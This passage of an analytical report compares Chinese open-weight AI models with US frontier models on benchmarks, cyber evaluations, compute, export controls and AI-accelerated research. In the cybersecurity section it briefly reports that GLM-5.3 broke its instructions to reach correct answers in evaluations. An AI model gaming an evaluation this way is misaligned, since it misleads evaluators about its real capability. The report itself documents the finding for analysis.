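In July 2026 these disagreements became a public argument. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and, in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, promised frontier performance in coding, knowledge work and reasoning. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead*. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought the gap with the United States could shrink to weeks.

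Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the best public American models, in the evaluator Arena's ranking of front-end coding. It scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, against 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Fable 5, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. In Moonshot's own table of 35 benchmarks, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, objected to the choice of tests. Of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agents, and none tested long documents or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. From the few results available at the time, scaling01 estimated an ECI of 155.5, which put K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. By the same method, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index.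 Epoch AI's own score for K3, published later, puts the lag at 4.4 months.

The two indexes also lead to opposite forecasts. When scaling01 extended the trends, Chinese models overtook American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027 but never on the ECI. The forecasts differ mainly because the indexes use different tests. By scaling01's count, tests of agents and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index, so it is a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general capability.

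Axios had also mixed two scales when it inferred that the American lead had suddenly collapsed. It compared K3's rankings with CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind. On the Intelligence Index, V4 Pro had been only 2.2 months behind, and K3 cut that lag by less than a month.

The sceptics' explanation, that K3 had been trained for the tests, does not fully account for its results either. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports results on a fully private benchmark of office work, in which models produce spreadsheets and other documents from thousands of input files. Moonshot could not have trained K3 on those questions, though it could have trained it on similar tasks. K3 came second with a rating of 1543, behind Fable 5 at 1574 and 727 points above Kimi K2.6. If the ratings work like chess ratings, evaluators would prefer Fable 5's work to K3's only about 54 percent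 of the time. However, K3 needed nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis composite, but Cloutier and colleagues wrote that they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it and partly because benchmarks measure real work imperfectly. The blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. But Interconnects' *Kimi K3* warned that many people who shape opinion about AI have an incentive to play down open models.

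Moonshot's claim holds up best for coding and knowledge work, where K3 was within weeks of the American models, and worst for reasoning, where it was months behind. A company choosing a coding assistant in July 2026 could reasonably have treated K3 and the American models as equals, but the gap in reasoning was too large for a government to consider the two countries' models equally capable overall.

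### The latest scores

Kimi K3 had the highest score of any open-weight model in Epoch AI's data of 1 September, at 157.3. In November Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. The gap is 16.7 points, compared with 5.2 points on the day K3 came out.

That figure is probably too high, because Kimi K3.1 Pro has since replaced K3 as the best open-weight model. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. Epoch AI had given GPT-6 Astra 169 on the ECI, so if K3.1 Pro also passed it there, the gap would be 5 points or less. But K3 ranked lower on the ECI than on the Intelligence Index, and K3.1 Pro may too. Raschka's comparison puts K3.1 Pro above Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 on the ECI in September. If that ordering holds on the ECI, the gap is at most 11.5 points. All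 three figures depend on Epoch AI not having shifted its scale much between September and November.

Intelligence Index scores need the same care, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests. K3 scored 57 in July and 44 in October, although the model was the same (Schock 2026, *Aufholjagd: Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*). On the October version, K3.1 Pro scored 55, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, five days after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, and EconoTimes reported that by 4 December K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points. Unless the index changed again, the score gap roughly quadrupled in six weeks. Raschka puts K3.1 Pro at 337 and Fable 5.2 at 368 on the Progress Index, yet K3.1 Pro's lag has grown only by the days since its release.

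### The trend by period and by measure

The table gives the lag in months.

| Measure | Up to 2025 | January to June 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 3 on average, from January 2023 to October 2025 | 4 on average, or 6 by best estimates | 4.4 (Kimi K3, best estimate) |
| Private benchmarks (17-benchmark analysis) | Shortest around January 2025 | 8 to 10 | No result |
| Public benchmarks (17-benchmark analysis) | Shortest around January 2025 | 4 to 6 | No result |
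| CAISI | No comparable result | 8 (DeepSeek V4 Pro), 6 (GLM-5.2) | No result |
| Intelligence Index | 9.8 (DeepSeek V3) | 2.2 (DeepSeek V4 Pro), 3.4 (GLM-5.2) | 1.2 to 1.6 (Kimi K3) |
| Progress Index | 2.3 (Llama 3.1), 4.3 (R1) | No result | 3.1 (Kimi K3), 2.1 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

Whether the gap widened in the year and a half after R1 depends on the test. Open-weight models fell further behind on private benchmarks but gained ground on the Intelligence Index, which includes many coding and agent tasks. The gap on the ECI, which mixes both kinds of test, hardly changed. Most plausibly, open-weight developers kept pace on the kinds of work that everyone was training for and lost ground on unfamiliar problems.

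Every measurement since July 2026 shows a shorter lag, but all of them use scales on which open-weight models had already done well. The strongest evidence for a widening gap, the private-benchmark analysis, is out of date because nobody has yet repeated it with Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro.

The evidence of widening is stronger for the score gap than for the lag. The score gap grew sharply on the Intelligence Index in November, and probably on the ECI too, because the frontier jumped ahead of its earlier trend. So far, this evidence comes from one round of releases, and K3 showed in July that a single open-weight model can remove much of a score gap.

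## How second-tier systems do on long and difficult tasks

The ECI and similar indexes mix quick questions with long projects, and routine problems with very hard ones. A country that needs AI mainly for long or hard work could therefore be further behind than the roughly four months the ECI shows. The best evidence comes from cybersecurity, because the British and American governments both regularly test AI systems' skills in it, and attacking a computer network takes many steps that build on one another.

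### Short cyber tasks and a long one

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with older closed models on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest 18 tasks suit a technical person who knows little about security, and the hardest 8 require more than ten years' experience.

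GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Difficulty alone does not seem to widen the gap, since GLM-5.2 still matched the older models on the expert tasks, but eight tasks are too few to rule out a small drop.

The long test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best model at cyber tasks even when it was new. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were therefore at least two months further behind on the long task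 than on the short ones.

AISI considers the long test weaker evidence because it uses far fewer simulated networks than there are short tasks. The networks also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Every closed model that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek matched came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. We can't infer from a lag of four to seven months behind the older models how long the second tier will need to repeat those jumps.

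The open-weight models are cheaper to run. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ. One Opus run on the network costs as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs, but extra runs help only if some of them get past the point where the others fail.

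### Kimi K3 against the newest models

A week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation comparing it with the newest American models. One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and scores how far a model gets towards a working attack. The table combines the evaluation's results with the exact ExploitBench averages from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

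| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench, tasks solved at the hardest level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| The Last Ones, complete runs | No figure | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

K3 did much worse on these tests than on the ECI or in office work. Lack of preparation may be the reason, as it may be for DeepSeek V4 Pro's cyber results. According to scaling01, none of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's launch table were cyber tests.

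The joint evaluation has its own limits. Because of how K3 was hosted, the two institutes ran only some of their tests, and K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone. As in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, the American models ran without some of their safeguards. The results also show the gap in scores, not how many months K3 is behind, and they came after the frontier had jumped in April.

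Length alone can turn a small advantage on each step into a large difference in completion rates. If all 32 steps on the network were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, K3's one complete run in ten would imply a success rate of 93.1 percent per step (0.1^(1/32)). A completion rate of 65 percent, midway between those of the two best American models, would imply 98.7 percent per step (0.65^(1/32)), less than six points higher.

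Repeated attempts can close some of this gap. Ten independent attempts with a 10 percent chance each give a 65 percent chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt with the best American models. If repeated attempts could substitute for a better model, the case for needing frontier access would be weaker. But the 10 percent estimate rests on one success in ten attempts, so K3's true completion rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. K3 had no successes at ExploitBench's hardest level, so there is no evidence that more attempts would help there.

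### Cyber results since July

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed later in the summer. It scores 160 on the Cyber ECI, the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, which was the highest score of any open-weight model in October (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-5.4 scores 157, GPT-5.5 162 and Mythos Preview 165, while the leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both score 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

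Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, puts the lag at six to seven months, compared with AISI's four months on short tasks. Much of the difference arises because Epoch AI counted back from October, whereas AISI measures the time between the two models' releases. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was the first closed model in this comparison to score above GLM-5.3. Cloutier and colleagues discussed GLM-5.3 on 21 August, so it was out by then. By AISI's method, it was therefore at most four and a half months behind.

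Anthropic's researchers rate GLM-5.3 more highly than Epoch AI does. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, liken it to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete attacks without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was criticising GLM-5.3's weak safeguards, so it had some reason to stress how dangerous the model was. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular also saw it succeed at multi-stage attacks. In separate evaluations, it broke its instructions to get right answers, and evaluators who don't check for this will overrate a model.

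The newest result is also the best one for open-weight models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Mythos 5 dates from June and K3.1 Pro from October, a lag of about four months, or five counting to November, when Moonshot published the weights. Neither model completed the hardest network, so the test could have missed a difference between them at that level.

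### Hard problems outside cybersecurity

Epoch AI also tests how well models understand photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months and that open-weight models trail by about seven months. The questions aren't long, but few developers would have thought to train for them. The test has only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture, so chance can move a score near 80 percent by about 10 points in either direction. The best score rose about 5 points a month, so the estimated lag could be off by two months.

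In research mathematics the lag may be longer still, since K3 had not matched the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath. A year earlier, there was a similar lag on *WeirdML*, a benchmark of unfamiliar machine-learning problems. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, a 2025 online analysis, found that no open-weight model had caught up with OpenAI's o1 models on the benchmark after 11 months.

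Yet K3 is level with the best American models at some difficult jobs. scaling01 puts it at the frontier, alongside Claude Fable 5, in writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run fast, a specialised and valuable skill. On Artificial Analysis's private test of office work, K3 met 51 percent of the marking criteria, against 56 percent for Fable 5 and 42 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its analysis was as good as Fable 5's, though its documents looked worse than those of several rivals. Those tasks are long, so K3 can sustain long tasks in familiar kinds of work.

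### The length of task that open-weight models can handle

METR's task horizons measure how well AI models do on long software tasks, but METR has measured few open-weight models. It found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models worked on their own about as well as frontier models from late 2024. The log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* runs to May 2026, and the last open-weight model in it is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. A reader's comment under *How far behind are open models?* gives that model's horizon as 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out more than eight months earlier, in February 2025. GPT-5, released three months before Kimi K2 Thinking, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

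The 58-minute horizon is for a 50 percent success rate. At 80 percent the horizon was 15 minutes, but this figure is less reliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A slightly better model can therefore have a much longer horizon in that range. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, so ratios between horizons are more meaningful.

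The best systems have improved a lot since then. Cotra (2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a margin of error of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR has since added longer tasks, and Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models now handle tasks of about a working week and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

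At that pace, it matters a great deal whether the lag on long tasks is four months or seven. If the frontier's horizon is 40 hours and the second tier follows the same path, the second tier can handle tasks of about 19 hours with a four-month lag, but only about 10 hours with a seven-month lag.

### Paid projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests work that is closer to ordinary business. Its 240 projects are paid jobs that freelancers completed, ranging from architecture to video editing. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

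Scale Labs' July 2026 ranking lists no open-weight models, so nobody can use it to calculate how far they lag behind the best systems. Their absence may be partly because human judging is slow and expensive. Automatic judging isn't yet a substitute. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an AI judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 percent.

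The closed models' scores show how much difference a lag of a few months could make. Fable 5, released in June, completed 15.8 percent of projects to the required standard. Claude Fable 5.2, released five months later, scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's announcement. If the two tests were run in the same way, a model that trailed by five months would complete well under half as many projects. Other American models also trail Fable 5.2, with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21 percent in Anthropic's table.

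The index also suggests that, outside software, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Models fail at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finish in minutes some jobs that take people many hours.

To test whether AI could do its own staff's work, Epoch AI gave six models, including open-weight ones, 11 tasks, with one attempt at each and no human help. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed frontier models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those. On open-ended tasks, such as designing an informative experiment, the frontier models also fell short. The gap was therefore clearest on tasks of middling difficulty, because scores don't separate the models when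 a task is too hard or too easy for all of them.

### Why some hard tasks show a larger gap

Evaluators may get less out of open-weight models. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated them because it made no special effort to adapt its tests to them. The token limit doesn't seem to be the cause. When AISI allowed 20 times as many tokens per task and used its full set of 96 short tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models as before. The software around the model could matter more on long projects. The Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, the programs their developers built for them. A ministry that runs an open-weight model in a generic program also gives up that advantage, so this part of the gap affects real use as well as test results.

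Deliberate limits on cyber skill explain little of the second-tier systems' lag. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the cyber tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused only occasionally. A developer could still have left such skills out of training, on purpose or not. The Decoder suggests that K3 learned partly from Claude's answers, which contain little advanced cyber work because Anthropic blocks it. That would fit K3's strong coding and weak cyber results, but a lack of cyber training doesn't explain the lags in mathematics and furniture assembly.

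Weak persistence is harder to judge. AISI says its data can't show whether a model stalls because one step is too hard or because it loses track of a long plan. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped, which looks more like a single obstacle than a gradual loss of focus. K3's results also suggest specific obstacles. It completed 10 percent of its runs. If it had been equally likely to fail at each of the 32 steps, it would have averaged about 12 steps, but it averaged 17, so it probably failed mostly at a few hard later steps. Ten runs are too few to be sure.

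The explanation that second-tier systems have weaker underlying ability fits the short tests best, since a question about a photograph or a mathematics problem needs little persistence. K3.1 Pro, which Franzen describes as K3 with further training, complicates this explanation because it improved most on work that requires repeated coding, debugging and revision. If a few months of extra training brought it level with Mythos 5 on long cyber tasks, a fixed limit of the underlying model did not cause K3's shortfall in July.

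Narrower training explains most of these differences and also fits the results on general benchmarks. Second-tier models stay close to the frontier even on long tasks if their developers have trained them heavily for such work, but fall seven months or more behind on problems their developers have neglected. For a middle power, how common a task is may therefore matter more than how long it takes.

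### Whether the gap on hard tasks has grown

In cybersecurity, the lag has shrunk. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by six to ten months, and those released in spring 2026 by four to seven. In December, AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held" since the spring. On long tasks alone, the lag may have shrunk further, from nearly seven months for GLM-5.2 to four or five for K3.1 Pro, though the two results come from different simulated networks.

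Outside cybersecurity, nobody has repeated the same hard test often enough to show a trend. Second-tier systems lag by about seven months in furniture assembly and more than seven in mathematics, compared with a general lag of four months. This supports the claim that overall scores understate the gap on some hard problems, but it doesn't show that the gap is growing. The estimate of an eight-month lag in task horizons is a year old, and several much stronger open-weight models have come out since.

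The lag has shortened, but the difference in what the models can do has not shrunk. GLM-5.3 was still 11 points below the leaders on the Cyber ECI in October, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled in five months.

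## What could make the leaders pull away

Suppose the best frontier model gains 14 points a year on the ECI, about its actual pace since September 2024, while the best open-weight model gains 12. A gap of 8 points becomes 10 after a year and 12 after two, and the open-weight model's lag grows from 6.9 months to 8.6 and then 10.3. Nobody would spot this quickly in the scores, because a single release can hide it. Kimi K3's release narrowed the gap by 5.3 points, more than two and a half years of widening at this rate. The causes of widening may therefore be a better guide than the recent trend to whether the leaders will pull away.

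The gap grows only if the leader improves faster than the follower, and a large but fixed advantage does not guarantee that. Researchers often combine a developer's advantages into effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. If capability rises by the same number of points each time effective compute doubles, a leader with ten times the follower's effective compute stays the same number of points ahead until that ratio changes. If, for illustration, a 14-point lead requires ten times the follower's effective compute, a 12-point lead requires 7.2 times. Widening the gap from 12 to 14 points in a year, as in the example, would therefore require the ratio to grow by about 40 percent that year.

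### Computing power

Developers use computing power for experiments and for agents that assist their own staff, as well as for training models and running them for customers. Experiments can extend a lead more than a bigger training run, which produces one better model, because they uncover improvements that carry over to every later model. A developer that can run more experiments than its rivals may improve faster year after year, as long as the rivals don't learn the results. Running thousands of agents at once adds to this advantage, since the agents can write the code for the experiments and carry them out.

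The American lead in computing power is large. The consultancy BCG (2026) puts data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 at more than 50 gigawatts in the United States, 31 in China and 12 in the European Union. Those totals include data centres that do no AI work. For AI chips alone, BCG cites an estimate by Exponential View that the United States has eight times China's computing power. CFR's figures for May 2025 imply a ratio of five to one. The two estimates use different methods, so the difference between them doesn't show that the lead has grown.

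Spending suggests the lead will last. The top American technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, compared with $63 billion in China, and BCG expects the American figure to pass $800 billion in 2026. BCG nevertheless judges that China is closing the gap in computing power, but it scores countries on total data-centre capacity and formal access to advanced chips, which are weak indicators of how many AI chips they have.

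OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) at the end of 2025, and Anthropic probably had more than a million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's tripled in 2025. If OpenAI kept up that pace and second-tier developers' computing power only tripled each year, OpenAI's advantage over them would grow by about a third a year, close to the 40 percent in the example. This is only a rough indication, because there are no good figures for the second tier's growth.

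The leaders' faster growth in computing power could widen the gap for only a few years. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, and their total quadruples every year while the world's triples. They hold 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. From then on they can hardly grow faster than the world's supply of chips. To keep quadrupling, they would need worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres, already approaching $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

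### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. They may also have evaded the controls in other ways. TechCentral.ie's *US v China* reports that in July the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested Moonshot had got round the controls to build Kimi K3, and that the Commerce Department was investigating.

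A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for arrangements that would give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), people familiar with the matter say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

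A single developer's average lag is its lag at release plus half the interval between its releases. If every new model came out 4.4 months behind, as Kimi K3 did, the average lag would be 7.4 months with releases every six months and 10.4 months with releases every twelve. With less computing power, Moonshot might not get that close at each release. But other Chinese developers also release models, and Moonshot publishes interim versions such as K3.1 Pro, which came out less than four months after K3.

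Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November but is already late, according to The Business Times' sources. One of them blames the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, and says the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times as large. If that is right, a shortage of chips partly pushes developers to use them better.

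Press forecasts are gloomier. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes companies under pressure from Washington and their American rivals, and Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. But the rule is only weeks old, and Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete cut-off, whereas American officials could grant some licences. Some of China's shortage is also self-imposed. BCG reports that state-funded Chinese data centres now have to use domestic chips, and that ByteDance could not deploy high-end American chips even after Washington allowed more exports.

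Although the rule targets China, it could hurt middle powers that rely on Chinese open-weight models as a fallback. It could also free some chips for others to rent. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting one of Nvidia's newer chips fell 7 percent in November. If American developers take up that capacity, the rule will have moved computing power from the followers to the leaders.

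### Revenue from the best models

The leading companies' revenue gives some support to Winter-Levy and Leicht's argument that a lead pays for itself. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) finds that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold early in 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth speeds up even if neither company's does.

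The leading companies quickly turn revenue into computing power. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that Epoch AI considers almost certainly unsustainable. Its spending on computing power was due to double from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next.

Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave Anthropic chips that xAI, a competitor, could have used to develop its own frontier models. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of a 30 percent rise in the price of renting AI chips by May. A middle power that rents computing power for a national model pays those higher prices without comparable revenue.

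Cheap competition could keep the leaders from turning revenue into a wider lead. BCG puts the price of Kimi K2.6 at $1.71 per million tokens, compared with $11.25 for GPT-5.5. Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that open-weight models could turn AI models into a commodity if they stay close enough to the frontier at a fraction of the cost, which would be disastrous for the leaders' margins. Revenue can therefore widen the gap only while customers think the better models are worth the higher price. A follower with other income, such as Alibaba with its retail and cloud businesses, may also keep investing without earning much from its models.

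### AI that speeds up AI research

The leading developers increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, and the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic accepts that counting lines of code overstates the gain. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, which the company also considers somewhat too high.

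Faster engineering speeds up AI progress by much less than it speeds up engineers. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, estimates that a 1.6-fold speedup in engineering yields only about a 1.15- to 1.2-fold speedup overall, because progress also depends on other kinds of research work and on computing power for experiments. A simple formula shows the limit. If a share f of the work runs s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

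overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

The essay's estimates are consistent with engineering making up about 35 to 44 percent of the work. Even infinitely fast engineering would then make progress only 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast. For a larger speedup, AI would also have to help decide which experiments to run.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carried them out on a single H100. Each attempt had 40 hours of chip time. The paper compared the model's results with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent.

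Jaffe and Sherburn score models by how little chip time they need. If an expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a result and the model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The best models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

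But while models have become much quicker at matching experts' results, the quality of their final results has kept improving at the old pace. Measured against the experts' results and ignoring chip time, it has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. The tasks also had quick feedback and clear scores, which much real research lacks. Anthropic had a similar experience with one open problem in AI safety, where two researchers had closed 23 percent of a performance gap in a week. Its agents closed 97 percent, but the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

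The best evidence on the overall effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main finding, as summarised by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

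All this can speed up followers as well as leaders. Every model in TasteVal had been released, so a rival with access could buy the same help. The essay suggests that outsiders using Anthropic's best public models may gain more engineering speed than OpenAI does from its internal ones. The leader gains ground only if its researchers use better AI than its rivals can get.

Leading companies could pull away by using their new models for research before releasing them. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for four months before anyone else can. If efficiency keeps doubling every three months, as it has recently, the company's experiments would be about 2.5 times as efficient as those of a rival using the previous model. On the slower trend in final results, which double every 14.6 months, the advantage would be only about 1.2 times. In either case the company would improve faster,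 so the gap could keep growing even if the head start stayed at four months. If the faster research also lengthened the head start, the lead would compound.

Experiments could still hold the process back, because testing ideas takes chips and time. Anthropic lists other possible obstacles, including a shortage of electricity and the possibility that scaling up today's methods can't produce good research judgement. It thinks a stall is unlikely, and according to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

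### Secret algorithms and data

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published figures that make training compute look less important and secrecy more important. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses the term "algorithmic progress" for better algorithms, data and training techniques, which let a model reach the same ability with less computation.

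Kaplan adds that outside estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis, had guessed about 10²⁷ operations for Mythos. That guess might still be right because, as a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* points out, a claim about "most" models leaves room for Mythos and Fable to have used more.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is small for a company of Anthropic's size. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a reasonable assumption for training, the run would take a million of them about three days, or 50,000 of them about two months. The 10²⁶ figure also covers the later stages of training, according to backslashN. A large middle power could buy or rent 50,000 chips, but it could not easily get the knowledge needed to turn 10²⁶ operations into a frontier model.

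A lead in computing power still has value, since Kaplan describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If the final training run takes so little of a company's chip time, most of the rest is available for serving customers and for the experiments that produce better algorithms. The case that a compute lead matters therefore depends more on research than on the size of any one model.

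Kaplan's evidence comes from one company. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its peers, so other leading companies may depend more on large training runs. Anthropic's disclosure that most of this year's Claude models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations also supports its proposal to start regulation at 10²⁵, though McCandlish says the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

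Better data may be the most valuable secret. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of published designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. A developer can keep its data secret even if it publishes its weights, because the weights reveal the model's design but not the text it learned from.

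But everything in that experiment was public, and the combined gain of about 44 times was available to every follower. Secrecy therefore widens the gap only to the extent that private methods improve faster than published ones. Patel and Han's largest models also used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶. They think careful data selection may matter less for large models, and that better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs workable.

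Anthropic acts as if its methods are worth hiding. It told METR that its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Cloutier and colleagues doubt that such secrets last. In their account, each era begins when a frontier developer makes an advance and pulls ahead, and ends when others have worked out what it did and copied it. If they are right, secrecy delays followers, but the gap would widen only if leaders made new discoveries faster than others could copy earlier ones.

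### Unreleased models

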